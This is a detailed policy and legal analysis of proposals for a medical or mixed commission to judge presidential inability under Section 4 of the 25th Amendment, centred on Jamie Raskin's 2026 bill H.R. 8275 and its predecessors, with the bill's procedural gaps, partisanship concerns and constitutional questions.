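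The fear that a panel would persecute the president predates both plans. William Rogers, Eisenhower's attorney general, warned in 1958 that elaborate machinery for examining presidents would let a hostile commission "harass the president constantly" and would degrade the office. Abrams replied that his committee would meet only once a year or when someone had reason to think the president was significantly impaired. This is a good reply because the members could not call themselves into session and nobody could time the annual examination to embarrass the president. But a committee that cannot convene itself would also do nothing if the physician and the vice president kept quiet about a president's illness. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the committee open a review based on officials' reports if at least four of its six members agreed.

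### What an examination can show

Both plans assume that doctors can learn something useful by testing a president's mind. Three of Reagan's White House physicians said they tested his mind at annual examinations by asking him to count down from 100 by sevens and to answer other standard questions. Abrams notes that a fourth, a urologist who was chief physician from 1985 to 1987, admitted to being less thorough at times. Researchers still disagree about whether Reagan declined in office. Kapur and Begam (2026), in *Medical screening of elderly Heads of State*, report that some see signs of Alzheimer's disease in his press conferences, while others think the evidence does not support that conclusion.

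Doctors commonly screen for dementia with short tests such as the Mini-Mental State Examination and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. Kapur and Begam consider these relatively crude because they often miss real decline and do not reliably distinguish types of dementia. Frontotemporal dementia can go unrecognised for years because people dismiss the patient's behaviour as eccentric. Kapur and Begam propose that every head of state over 70 have a yearly assessment with full neuropsychological testing and brain imaging, under a senior neurologist, a senior psychiatrist and a senior neuropsychologist. This panel resembles the half of Abrams's committee that deals with the brain and mind. But they do not say who would appoint it or receive its findings, the questions that took up most of Abrams's effort.

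Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive decline and political leadership*, recommend a cognitive assessment that falls between a screening test and a full examination. It would cover six areas: executive function (planning, deciding and adapting), attention, perception and movement, language, learning and memory, and social cognition (reading other people's emotions and intentions). They would begin with candidates for federal office, whatever their age, and grade them pass or fail. They doubt that the law could require this, because the Constitution already sets the qualifications for federal office, so they hope it will become a custom, like releasing tax returns.

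No such custom exists yet. *Cognitive Decline and the U.S. Presidency* (Fisher and Sanbar, 2025) points to the lack of documented cognitive assessments for Joe Biden, despite his history of neurosurgery. In April 2026 Raskin asked Donald Trump's physician to arrange a comprehensive neuropsychological assessment.

A good examination can show which abilities have weakened and, if doctors repeat it, how quickly. This is the best argument for examining a president every year. A highly educated politician may lose a good deal of ability and still score well on a test designed for the general population, but comparing his results over time could reveal the loss. Even so, a good result may not stay accurate for long. Gong and colleagues explain that the brain can compensate for widespread damage for years before reaching a tipping point, whereas a small stroke in the wrong place can cause major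 disruption at once.

Working out what a given score means for the job is much harder. Researchers can check how surgeons perform by looking at their patients. Gong and colleagues cite one study in which patients of older surgeons died more often after carotid artery surgery, and another in which mothers had fewer complications when their obstetricians were more experienced. Nobody can do the same for presidents, because fewer than fifty people have held the office and there is no agreed measure of success. Ageing also affects abilities unevenly. Speed and the ability to learn new material decline, while vocabulary and expert knowledge hold up until about 80, and a president needs all of them. Gong and colleagues propose a pass mark but do not say what it should be.

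Some conditions impair a leader less in office than test results suggest. John Fetterman won a Senate seat about six months after a major stroke that left him with a language disorder, and disability advocates argued that someone can do the job differently and still do it well. Gong and colleagues suggest that mild depression or mania can even help a leader in a crisis, and their examples include Lincoln, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. A panel should give this claim little weight because it relies heavily on diagnosing famous people long after the event.

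Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut shows how an employer can use results like these. It screened 141 of its medical staff, and about a quarter had minor abnormalities and kept their credentials. Another 18, all over 70, had cognitive deficits. Six retired and 12 agreed to limit their practice under close supervision. A hospital can stop a surgeon from operating but let him keep seeing patients. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, a president keeps all his powers or loses all of them, so a finding of moderate impairment, though useful to a hospital, leaves the vice president and Cabinet with a much harder choice.

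### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

Abrams wanted his committee to publish its significant findings, and Gilbert strongly objects. He relies on the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who argued that a president's power to persuade depends on his reputation among the people who govern with him. Public news of an illness would damage that reputation. In 1955, Eisenhower's cardiologist found an aneurysm in the president's heart. Gilbert thinks announcing it might unfairly have kept Eisenhower from running or winning in 1956. The aneurysm never ruptured, and Eisenhower lived until 1969, outliving his 1956 opponent.

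This argument depends on hindsight. Eisenhower's doctors could not have known in 1956 that the aneurysm would hold, and the voters took the risk without knowing it existed. Disclosure also need not destroy a leader. Bellamy mentions a prime minister of Norway who announced in 1998 that he was withdrawing to a cabin to rest, which newspapers reported as leave for depression. He came back after nearly a month and said he had regained his strength. This is only one case, from a small country with a parliamentary system, but he had told the public about a condition politicians usually hide.

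Abrams argued that medical confidentiality has many exceptions. American law requires doctors to report gunshot wounds, communicable diseases, suspected child abuse and conditions that make a driver unsafe. Airline pilots accept regular heart tests knowing that an abnormal result goes to their employer and may end their careers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, have annual physicals. Members of the committee would examine the president but never treat him, and he would have known the rules before he ran.

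Abrams also appealed to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may break confidentiality to protect people whom a patient intends to harm. By the same reasoning, he thought, the committee would have a duty to tell the public about any serious illness that might weaken a president's decisions. According to the Aspen Institute, the psychiatrist Bandy Lee, who edited a collection of essays on Trump's mental health, likened the doctor's role in declaring a president unfit to the *Tarasoff* duty and to the isolation of a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis.

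*Tarasoff* does not fit Abrams's case well. It concerned a patient who meant to hurt someone, whereas a president with dementia usually intends no harm. It also concerned a therapist treating a patient, and Abrams says his committee would not treat the president. The comparison with pilots is better, because pilots accept examination as a condition of the job. It also avoids diagnosis at a distance. The American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater Rule" of 1973 generally bars its members from giving professional opinions on public figures, and in 2017 the American Medical Association advised doctors not to diagnose people in the news whom they have not examined. Gong and colleagues observe that doctors routinely ignore both. Members of a standing committee would have examined the president, so they would not need to speculate.

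A president could consent to an examination without agreeing to publish everything the doctors find. A public report could cover only how well the president's mind and body are working, while the vice president received the details. In 1956, voters might have learned from such a report that Eisenhower's thinking was sound and that he had a serious heart condition, but not the details of the aneurysm. Gilbert would probably still object, but the president would have to disclose less than Abrams wanted.

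### A president with good and bad days

Slow dementia is the hardest test for either plan. *Alzheimer's Dementia and the Presidency*, a study of how the disease would affect the office, puts the start of cognitive difficulties between 3 and 20 years before family and friends recognise the problem. Confusion and clarity can alternate within a day, and no event like a stroke marks the beginning. Suppose a president of 76 starts to lose his short-term memory in the second year of his first term. His physician puts it down to tiredness, and his aides move important meetings to the morning, when he is at his best. The vice president notices that the president has twice reversed a decision without remembering that he had made it.

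In a hypothetical case under Park's original plan, the commission examines the president at the start of his term and again a year later. His memory scores have dropped. The doctors rate him 15 to 35 per cent impaired, depending on the day, and send their report to the vice president. If she does nothing, the public does not learn of the findings. If she decides to act, the commission must vote in place of the Cabinet. On a commission of eight, the four members from the president's side point to his good mornings and vote no. The declaration fails, and she cannot turn to the Cabinet instead.

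Under Abrams's plan the examination and the falling scores are much the same, but the committee publishes a summary, so the vice president cannot claim she has not seen it. She and eight department heads still have to decide, and they would have trouble justifying a declaration on the scores alone. Yale lawyers writing in Just Security think that signs of ageing, such as fewer appearances and shorter hours, would probably not meet the standard of Section 4 without concrete evidence that the president cannot carry out his core responsibilities, but that repeated episodes of incoherence might, if the officials also consulted medical experts. The committee supplies the medical evidence, but the rest has to come from aides who have seen the president on his bad afternoons and have the most to lose by talking.

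If the vice president and Cabinet did act, the president could contest the declaration in writing on one of his good days. Congress would then have up to 21 days to compare his performance in interviews with two years of test results. Abrams's committee would help here, because a series of examinations is better evidence than one lively press conference. But 34 senators could still restore him, and the vice president would know this before acting.

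She would most likely wait. Abrams thought that a president who expected a public report might prefer to step aside voluntarily under Section 3, but Section 3 works better for an operation than for a disease that does not improve. The published results would matter more when the president sought a second term, because his party and the voters could see several years of declining scores.

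## How the commission in Jamie Raskin's bill would work

The *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties of the Office Act* (H.R. 8275) would create a 17-member commission in the legislative branch to serve as the "other body" under Section 4. Doctors would have a vote, as in Bert Park's original plan, but they would sit alongside former senior officials. Herbert Abrams's plan left the decision on whether a president could serve to the vice president and Cabinet. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat and constitutional law scholar, introduced the bill on 14 April 2026, after earlier versions in 2017 and 2020.

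### Seventeen members and four grounds

The Speaker and minority leader of the House and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate would each choose two physicians, one of them a psychiatrist. The two Democratic leaders would jointly choose four former officials, and the two Republican leaders would choose four more. Each former official must have served as president, vice president, attorney general, surgeon general, or secretary of state, the Treasury or defense. These 16 members would elect a chair from outside the group, who must be a doctor or have held one of the same offices.

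Each party always has one leader in each chamber, so each party would fill eight seats no matter who controlled Congress. According to a press release from Rep. Jamie Raskin's office, each of the four leaders would choose four former officials. That would make 16, but the bill provides for eight.

The bill bars from the commission anyone who holds elected office at any level, works for the federal government or belongs to the armed forces, including the reserves. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *25th Amendment Background & Commission Legislation Overview* explains that the sponsors wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and problems with the chain of command. This excludes the White House physician and the serving Cabinet, but not people who have left those jobs. A president's former attorney general could serve, whether the two parted on good or bad terms.

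The mixture partly answers the objection that doctors cannot judge inability, since eight members would know from experience what senior officials need from a president. But all 17 would vote on the same question, so a psychiatrist and a former secretary of state would have equal say about both brain scans and the demands of the presidency. Unlike Abrams's plan, the bill does not require a neurologist, although the hardest cases are likely to involve strokes or dementia.

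To make a finding, the commission must conclude that a temporary or permanent impairment has left the president without "sufficient understanding or capacity" to do the job. The bill lists four possible causes:

- physical illness or disability
- mental illness or deficiency
- alcohol or drug use
- any other condition or contingency that makes the president unable to carry out his duties.

The fourth ground is nearly circular, because it defines inability as whatever makes a president unable to serve. It is presumably meant to cover unforeseen cases, such as the capture of a president, which Birch Bayh had in mind in 1965. But it fits poorly with the rest of the bill, because the commission can investigate only through a medical examination, and doctors could not examine a captured president. A majority might also try to use the fourth ground against a president who had no diagnosis but whose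 conduct alarmed them. They would still have to find that he was impaired, a term the bill does not define.

### From a resolution to a report

The commission would act only after Congress ordered an examination by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and which the president cannot veto. The bill fixes the resolution's title and limits its text to the order itself, so members could not use it to list their complaints about the president.

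The bill borrows its fast-track procedure from section 2908 of the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990. Under that law, an independent commission recommended military bases for closure, and the closures went ahead unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval, normally within 45 days. Section 2908 set deadlines to guarantee opponents a vote in time and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, to prevent a committee from killing such a resolution or delaying it for long. Raskin's bill replaces the Armed Services Committees with the Judiciary Committees. It also cuts the committee stage from 20 days to 48 hours and allows a floor vote on the first day after that, rather than the third.

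Suppose members introduce matching resolutions in the House and Senate at noon on a Monday. Each chamber's Judiciary Committee has until about noon on Wednesday to act on its resolution, or it loses control of it. That afternoon a member in each chamber announces plans to call up the resolution. On Thursday the member moves to do so, and the chamber votes on the motion without debate. If the motion passes, the chamber debates the resolution for at most two hours and then votes on it without amendments. These limits matter most in the Senate, where opponents of ordinary legislation can usually keep debate going until 60 senators vote to end it.

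Under Section 2908, the two houses also don't have to reconcile their versions. If the House passes its resolution first, the Senate takes its own resolution through the same steps but casts its final vote on the House's text. In the Monday example, both houses could adopt that text by Thursday afternoon. The commission would then have 72 hours, until Sunday afternoon, to examine the president, and another 72 hours after finishing to send its report to the Speaker and the president pro tempore of the Senate. If everyone used all the time available, the report would arrive on Wednesday, nine days after the process began.

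The sponsors' overview describes a slower route, in which one chamber passes the resolution and sends it to the other, which then begins the same steps. This would add about three days, or more over a weekend. It is also unclear whether section 2908 allows this, since a chamber votes on the other's resolution only at the end of proceedings on one of its own. Supporters would do better to introduce the resolution in both chambers on the same day.

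Congress could move faster if its leaders wanted to. A committee could approve the resolution on the day it arrived, the chambers could vote the next day, and the commission could examine an unconscious president in an hour. That would still be too slow if the president were shot. The vice president and Cabinet can act at once, so the commission makes more sense for an illness that lasts for weeks or months.

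Any member of either house could use the fast track. Under section 2908, a member may move to take up a resolution even if the chamber has already rejected the same motion. One determined opponent of the president could therefore make colleagues vote on his health repeatedly. Eisenhower's attorney general feared that a hostile commission would harass presidents in this way, but here Congress would do it. The votes would be quick and the majority could keep voting no, but each vote would attract press coverage.

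A majority could also remove the fast track. Section 2908 is formally a rule of each house, and each house keeps its constitutional right to change its rules. The House's official manual, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, records an example from September 2005, when the House restricted the motion to take up a base-closure resolution. The borrowed rules therefore protect a resolution from an unfriendly committee chair or a Senate minority, but not from a House majority that does not want to vote on it.

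Recesses cause a smaller problem. The base-closure law pauses the committee's deadline while either house is adjourned for more than three days, but that provision is in section 2904, and Raskin's bill borrows only section 2908. The 48 hours would therefore apparently run out during the August recess, but the resolution would wait until members returned, because the bill does not provide for recalling them.

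The commission would also examine the president only once, not every year as Park and Abrams wanted. Although it would be a standing body, its members would have no earlier results of their own and could not examine the president again without another resolution. Three days may be enough to find a stroke, but a president in the early stages of dementia could seem well for that long.

### Nine votes out of 17

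Section 4 requires a majority "of such other body", so a full commission would need nine votes to declare a president unable to serve. Each party's leaders would choose eight members. If those members all voted with the party that appointed them, the chair would decide the result.

Electing a chair is therefore the most important thing the commission does before any crisis, and the bill gives it three days to do so at the start. The 16 members choose by simple majority, and the bill has no way to break an eight-to-eight tie. If anyone fails to make an appointment, the commission consists of the members who have been properly appointed, so a deadlocked commission could still act with 16 members. It would still need nine votes for a majority, so either side would have to win over at least one member from the other.

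This gives the president's party a reason to reject every candidate for chair. Without a chair, its opponents need to persuade someone the president's party chose, rather than a chair who belongs to neither group of eight. Park's evenly divided commission would have had the same feature.

If the president's party boycotted the commission, it would have no votes and could no longer block a finding. Suppose its leaders appoint nobody. The other party's leaders still appoint eight members, and because the bill sets the quorum for electing a chair at half the appointed members plus one, five of them are enough to hold the election. The eight choose a ninth member as chair, and five of the nine then make a majority.

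If only eight of the 16 seats are filled, those eight members could carry on without a chair, and five would still be a majority. A lawyer would therefore achieve little by objecting that they cannot elect a chair because the bill requires a majority "of the 16 members", which is nine votes. Members who want to block the election are in a stronger position if they accept their seats and then stay away. With all 16 seats filled, the quorum is nine, so the absence of either side's eight members would prevent the election.

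The bill sets no quorum for the finding itself. This is probably harmless, since Section 4 refers to a majority of the body, not of those who attend.

### The vice president's agreement

Even a unanimous commission would need the vice president's agreement to transfer the president's powers. The bill is loose on this point, because it requires the commission to send its report, including "the declaration described in section 4", "in consultation with the Vice President" rather than with the vice president's agreement. If the vice president disagrees, the report must include a statement of the reasons.

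The vice president would still have to agree with the commission, because the 25th Amendment requires it and an ordinary statute cannot change the Constitution. These provisions, read alone, suggest that he would only comment on the commission's decision. The sponsors understand that his agreement is required, and House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *FAQs* explain that he would take over only if he and a majority of the commission both found the president unable to serve. Cervantes, in *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*, reported for USA Today that under the bill's text the findings could remove Trump temporarily only if Vice President JD Vance signed off on them. That requirement comes from the amendment, not the bill's text.

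The gap could matter if ten members find the president unable to serve and the vice president neither objects nor signs. The Speaker would then receive a report containing what the statute calls the Section 4 declaration, with no dissent attached. Someone would argue that the vice president consulted, raised no objection and so agreed. The better view is that silence does not transfer power, because the amendment requires a written declaration from the vice president as well as from the other body. *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* cites Feerick's finding that the amendment's sponsors envisaged a single joint document. The bill could avoid the argument by requiring the vice president's signature on any declaration of inability.

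If the vice president openly disagreed with the commission, there would be a different kind of confusion. The president would stay in power after the commission had formally declared to Congress that he could not do his job. The declaration would have no legal force, but foreign governments and investors would see it.

Requiring the vice president to give reasons is still a good idea. At present, a vice president who doubts the president's capacity can ignore the question indefinitely, as George H. W. Bush could in 1981. Under Raskin's bill, the vice president would have about six days after Congress acted to answer in writing, though the bill sets no penalty for declining.

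The report must state "whether" the president is able to serve, so the commission would apparently have to certify a healthy president as fit. Section 4 provides for no such certificate. The certificate would have no legal effect, but a president who received one would quote it, and it could discourage a vice president and Cabinet who disagreed from acting.

### The four-day limit

If the commission and the vice president agree that the president is unable to serve, the vice president becomes acting president. If the president then writes to Congress that he is well, only a second declaration within four days can stop him from resuming his powers. The sponsors' overview describes the commission sending this second declaration, but the bill contains no provision for one.

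The commission's only stated duty is to examine the president "if directed by Congress", and it reports after an examination. Read strictly, the bill would require a new resolution from Congress before the commission could send a second declaration. If the Judiciary Committees used their full 48 hours, the floor votes would come on the third day at the earliest. The commission would then have about a day for an examination and report for which the bill allows six days. Congress could save two days by moving the resolution through committee at once, but only if leaders in both chambers cooperated and members were in Washington. A president who sent his letter on the Friday before a recess would probably resume his powers because no second declaration arrived in time.

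The other, more generous reading is probably better. The bill makes the commission the body that will "carry out section 4", and the Constitution itself gives that body the power to send a second declaration. The members could rely on the examination they had just completed and vote again in an afternoon. The president's lawyers would argue that Congress had created a body that acts only on instructions. If judges stayed out of the dispute, as Gustafson expects, two people would each have an arguable claim to the presidency for four days.

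The vice president could turn to the Cabinet for the second declaration only if the commission shares the Cabinet's role rather than replacing it. Raskin's office says the vice president could act with either body. PolitiFact described the almost identical 2020 bill as creating a body that would take over the Cabinet's role, which is the usual reading of the clause. Javits suggested in 1965 that a bill could settle the question, but Raskin answers it only in his press release.

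Adding two sentences to the bill would fix most of these problems. One would allow the commission to join a second declaration by majority vote, without a new resolution or examination. The other would state that the Cabinet keeps its power. A court might still have to decide whether Congress was entitled to enact the second sentence, but Congress's intent would be clear.

Under the strict reading, a vice president who privately feared that the president had dementia could not ask the commission to look into it. He would have to publicly persuade majorities in both houses to order an examination before any doctor had confirmed his fears, whereas Abrams's plan would have let him go directly to the committee.

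### A president who refuses

The bill would require the commission to examine the president, but he would have no obligation to cooperate and would face no penalty for refusing. The commission would have no power to summon him or anyone else. It would have to take any refusal by him "into consideration" in reaching its conclusion.

It is hard to know how much a refusal should count. Refusal is not one of the four grounds, and a healthy president could have good reasons to refuse. He might regard the commission as unconstitutional, or think that submitting to one examination would invite a new resolution every month. But a president too ill to recognise his own deficits, the case that worried Toole, is also likely to refuse. A refusal is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it might count for more alongside a recent fall or several public episodes of confusion.

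If the president refused to be examined, the commission would have little other evidence. The bill sets aside the federal medical privacy rules for the commission's report, so the members can disclose what they find, but it does not oblige the White House physician to hand over the president's records or the president's aides to give evidence. The Goldwater Rule would also constrain the four psychiatrists, because they would not have examined the president. The rule would not apply to the eight former officials, so a refusal might shift influence from the doctors to the politicians.

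A president's refusal to be examined also makes the deadline unclear. The commission must report within 72 hours of "completing the examination", and if the president never appears, there is no examination to complete. The drafters clearly expected a report in this situation, since they told the commission to weigh the refusal in it, but they did not set a date. A majority of the commission could postpone the report for weeks or declare the examination over as soon as the president refused. A deadline that ran from the adoption of the resolution would solve the problem.

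### What changed after 2017

Raskin's first version, the *Oversight Commission on Presidential Capacity Act* (2017), had more serious faults. It created an "other body" but gave it no role under Section 4. The commission would examine the president and report its findings to Congress, but the bill provided for no declaration of incapacity and gave the vice president no part in the process. Raskin's office nevertheless announced that year that the vice president would immediately take over if the president was incapacitated.

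The 2017 bill also allowed leaders to appoint members only in the 30 days after a presidential election. Had it become law that year, the commission would have had no members until November 2020. The commission's chair could be one of the two former officials already on it, which would have left it with ten members and made ties possible. The *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties of the Office Act* (2020), H.R. 8548, fixed these problems, and the 2026 bill repeats the 2020 text almost word for word.

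| | 2017 bill (H.R. 1987) | 2020 bill (H.R. 8548) | 2026 bill (H.R. 8275) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 doctors, 2 former officials, 1 chair | 8 doctors, 8 former officials, 1 chair | Same as 2020 |
| Majority | 6 of 11 | 9 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Grounds | Physical illness, mental illness, alcohol or drugs | The same, plus any other condition or contingency | Same as 2020 |
| Result | Report of findings | Section 4 declaration and report, "in consultation with" the vice president | Same as 2020 |
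| If leaders appoint nobody | No rule | Commission consists of the members appointed | Same as 2020 |
| First appointments | Within 30 days after a presidential election | Within 10 days of enactment | Within 10 days of enactment |
| First terms end | After 4 years | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2031 |
| Next appointments due | After the next presidential election | By 10 January 2025 | By 10 January 2029 |

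The change in membership reduced the doctors' power. The 2017 bill gave them eight of 11 seats, and six of them could have made a finding without anyone else's vote. Since 2020 the eight doctors have been one vote short of a majority, so they would need the vote of the chair or at least one former official to make a finding.

The last two rows of the table show a new mistake in the 2026 bill. Under the 2020 bill, the first members' terms ended days before the deadline for choosing their successors. The 2026 bill ends the first terms six years later than the 2020 bill did, but sets the next appointments only four years later. Leaders would have to choose a new commission by 10 January 2029, while the original members still had almost two years to serve. The bill allows only 17 members, so if a new president fell ill soon after taking office that month, both groups might claim the seats. The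 drafters could fix this by changing the end of the first terms from 2031 to 2029.

The bill also sets no fixed term for the chair, who comes under a separate provision. The four-year terms, and the longer first terms, apply only to the other 16 members. Since the chair may hold the deciding vote, this also needs correcting.

### The bill in December 2026

None of the three versions has had a vote. The 2017 bill went to a House subcommittee that May and stayed there, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1987* (2017), and LegiScan's *US HB8548* (2020) lists the second version as having died in committee. The House referred the 2026 bill to its Judiciary and Rules committees on the day Raskin introduced it. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8275* (2026) counted 84 cosponsors by early May, all Democrats. As of December 2026, the bill is still in committee, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January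 2027.

Raskin or another member could introduce the bill again in the new Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. A week after the vote they already had 255 House seats and could reach 56 in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *White House warns Democrats against probes into Trump administration*. They could now pass the bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate it would need 60 votes to end debate, because the fast-track rules apply to a resolution ordering an examination, not to the bill creating the commission.

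If Congress passed the bill, it would go to Donald Trump. The Daily Beast's *Democrats Seize House With Tub-Thumping Majority* reports that shortly before the elections, he predicted that if Republicans lost Congress, "I guess I'll become Mr. Veto." Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. On those seat counts, Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even if the bill became law, they would need the vice president to begin a case.

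Raskin seems to see the need for Vance's approval as an obstacle. NOTUS's *Democrats Weigh a Fight Over Impeachment or the 25th Amendment* cites a participant in a call among House Democrats who recalled him suggesting that impeachment was still the best path because it did not need that approval. A sitting president might be more willing to sign a bill if its commission began work only after the next inauguration, since it could never examine him. But H.R. 8275 would require the leaders to choose the commission's first members within ten days of the bill becoming law.

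## Is the Raskin commission legitimate, and would it be partisan?

Rep. Jamie Raskin's bill gives Democrats and Republicans eight seats each, and his office called it "scrupulously bipartisan" when he introduced it in April 2026. In the same press release, Raskin accused Donald Trump of threatening to destroy civilizations, violating Congress's war powers, insulting the Pope and likening himself to Jesus Christ. A Trump voter could fairly suspect that the sponsors had already decided what the commission should find.

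### Three bills under one president

Raskin has introduced a bill to create his commission three times, each while Trump was president. The first came in April 2017, eleven weeks after Trump took office. Raskin said then that Trump had "thrown our country into chaos at every turn" (Miller 2024, *Top Democrats who pushed 25th Amendment during Trump years silent*, Fox News). The bill had 20 cosponsors when Raskin's office announced it, and the Congressional Research Service later counted 67.

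The second bill came on 9 October 2020, a week after Trump announced that he had COVID-19 and 25 days before he stood for re-election. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020) lists 43 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, said at the launch that the bill was "not about President Trump", but added that he showed the need for it. Trump tweeted that her real aim was to replace Joe Biden with Kamala Harris after the election. McCarthy (2020) found no factual basis for this claim in a PolitiFact check. A resolution introduced in the Senate condemned the Speaker's "politicization" of the amendment.

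The 2026 bill, which again had only Democratic cosponsors, came a week after Trump threatened Iran that "a whole civilization will die tonight". According to Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026), more than 85 Democrats in Congress had already responded by calling for his removal through impeachment or the 25th Amendment. Some cosponsors were blunter than Raskin. Rep. Luz Rivas' office presented the bill as a way to hold Trump accountable in *Congresswoman Luz Rivas Co-Sponsors Bill to Hold Trump Accountable* (2026). Rep. Rob Menendez's office quoted him calling Trump "unhinged" and citing "clear indications" that he should be removed.

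Several of these complaints have little to do with capacity. A president who ignores Congress's war powers may be breaking the law, and one who insults the Pope may be rude, but either could have full mental capacity. CREW (2026), a Washington ethics watchdog that supports the bill, distinguished misconduct from incapacity more carefully than the bill's sponsors did. It described Section 4 as a failsafe for an objective incapacity, such as a serious stroke or severe dementia, and said the section does not permit removal over policy, "even if those policies have grave consequences".

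Raskin's record during Biden's presidency is the best evidence for the Republican side, because he does not seem to have introduced the bill in those four years. After Biden's disastrous debate with Trump in June 2024, Raskin's spokesperson told Fox News that he still thought Congress had a duty to create the body. But he saw no crisis that required immediate action, and did not want Congress to take up the subject as "a last-minute partisan political mission". The election was then four months away, whereas he had introduced his 2020 bill less than four weeks before that year's election.

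Biden's first two years were also the best chance Democrats have had to show that the commission was for every president. They controlled both chambers of Congress, and Republicans who doubted Biden's health would have had a reason to vote for it. Democrats would have had to ask Biden to sign a law that let doctors examine him. Raskin told Raw Story in 2026 that he wanted a permanent body "for every president — Democrat, Republican, Independent". He may well mean it, since his constitutional argument has hardly changed since 2017, but he has pressed for the commission only when the president was a Republican.

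Republicans were no more consistent. In February 2024, Ken Buck submitted *H. Res. 1030* (2024), which called on Vice President Harris to convene the Cabinet and declare Biden incapable. Chip Roy's *H. Res. 1336* (2024) made the same request the day after the debate, as did Nancy Mace's *H. Res. 1373* (2024) in July. Axios' *House Republicans seek to press their post-debate advantage* (2024) described the party as looking to capitalise on Biden's performance. None of the three resolutions proposed a new body. When Raw Story asked Republicans about Raskin's bill two years later, Senator Ted Cruz blamed "Trump Derangement Syndrome" and Representative Ralph Norman called questions about Trump's mental acuity "absurd". Senator John Cornyn objected to the choice of president but not to the commission itself, answering, "We should've done that during Biden's term."

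White House spokesman Davis Ingle went further, telling Axios that Democrats like Raskin had "intentionally covered up" Biden's serious mental and physical decline. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) had already disputed the charge, reporting that 14 former White House officials and aides gave nearly 60 hours of testimony to the Republican investigation and that all of them described a president who was engaged and capable. But these witnesses worked for Biden and would look bad if he had been failing. Carter distrusted White House staff for the same reason. Without an independent examination from those years, neither party can prove its case.

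This dispute is a good argument for independent doctors, but Raskin's commission would probably not have settled it. It can examine a president only if both houses order it to, and in 2024 Democrats controlled the Senate.

### What the safeguards would stop

In their House Judiciary Committee Democrats FAQs, the sponsors answer the charge of partisanship by pointing to the bill's equal appointments by party, its ban on serving officials, the need for the vice president's agreement, and the two-thirds vote required in both houses if the president objects. These rules make it very hard for the opposition to take power from a healthy president, especially since the vice president is normally the president's running mate. The Congressional Research Service cites a commentator who thought history showed that timid vice presidents were a greater danger than aggressive ones.

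The appointment rules protect less against partisanship than they seem to. The sponsors call the commission both "nonpartisan" and "bipartisan", but members of a nonpartisan body would be chosen for their independence. Party leaders would pick this commission's members, presumably with some idea of how they would vote. The ban on serving officials does not cover party donors, campaign advisers or the president's defeated opponents, so Democratic leaders could appoint Harris, whom Trump beat in 2024.

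Congress could avoid party appointments by adopting the model in a rival bill from 2017. Representative Earl Blumenauer's H.R. 2093 would have made every living former president and vice president a member for life, except any the Senate had convicted after an impeachment. The Congressional Research Service calls this the "distinguished statesmen" model. Nobody would choose the members, all of them would know the job, and voters would once have elected nearly all of them. But the group would be small, its political balance would depend on who was still alive, and it would include people the president had run against. In 2026, the members judging Trump would have included Harris and Mike Pence, who broke with him in 2021.

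None of the sponsors' safeguards applies to the first step. Simple majorities in both houses can order an examination without the agreement of the vice president or anyone in the president's party. Since the states ratified the amendment in 1967, the party opposed to the president has controlled both houses in about 24 of 60 years, and in those years it could have ordered an examination by itself. In the other years, some members of the president's party would have had to vote for one, and they would probably have done so only when his illness was already obvious.

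So the commission would be most active when a president faced a hostile Congress, since allies who controlled either chamber could protect him. A president is no more likely to be sick at those times than at others. The examination might still be fair, because doctors from both parties would take part. But the public would first hear of it as something the president's opponents had done to him, and it could damage a healthy president even if the commission cleared him. Herbert Abrams's annual examination avoids this problem because it would take place whoever controlled Congress. Raskin could adopt it and keep the resolution for emergencies.

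### Appointments and the separation of powers

Some objections to the commission would remain even if every member were fair. The first is about who chooses the members. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates "officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the president alone, the courts, or department heads choose lesser officers. The clause does not mention the leaders of Congress.

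In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. Leaders of the House and Senate had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be an officer appointed in the way the clause requires. People chosen by congressional leaders could gather and report information, because Congress can do that itself, but could not enforce the law.

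On this test, an advisory panel like Abrams's is fairly safe. So is Raskin's 2017 commission, despite its flaws, because it could only have reported its findings. The later versions gave members a vote on a Section 4 declaration, a power the Court might reserve for officers.

Supporters have two answers. One is that the members may not be officers. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held that a surgeon whom the government paid to examine pension claimants was not an officer because his duties were occasional and intermittent. Raskin's commissioners would work only when Congress called on them, and the U.S. House text gives them travel expenses but no salary. However, unlike the surgeon, they could help transfer the powers of the presidency, and a court would probably give that more weight than how often they work.

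Section 4 itself provides the better answer, because it lets Congress provide "such other body" by law and is newer and more specific than the Appointments Clause. John Feerick lists Congress itself among the options the drafters discussed. If Congress could do the job, it is hard to see why its leaders could not choose the people who do it. Opponents could reply that Section 4 doesn't say who may appoint the body's members, and that in *Buckley* the Court refused to read a power of appointment into Congress's broad authority over elections. But the Federal Election Commission, the agency at issue in *Buckley*, got its powers from a statute, whereas the "other body" gets its power to join a declaration directly from the Constitution. The commission would therefore probably survive an Appointments Clause challenge, though the Court has never ruled on Section 4.

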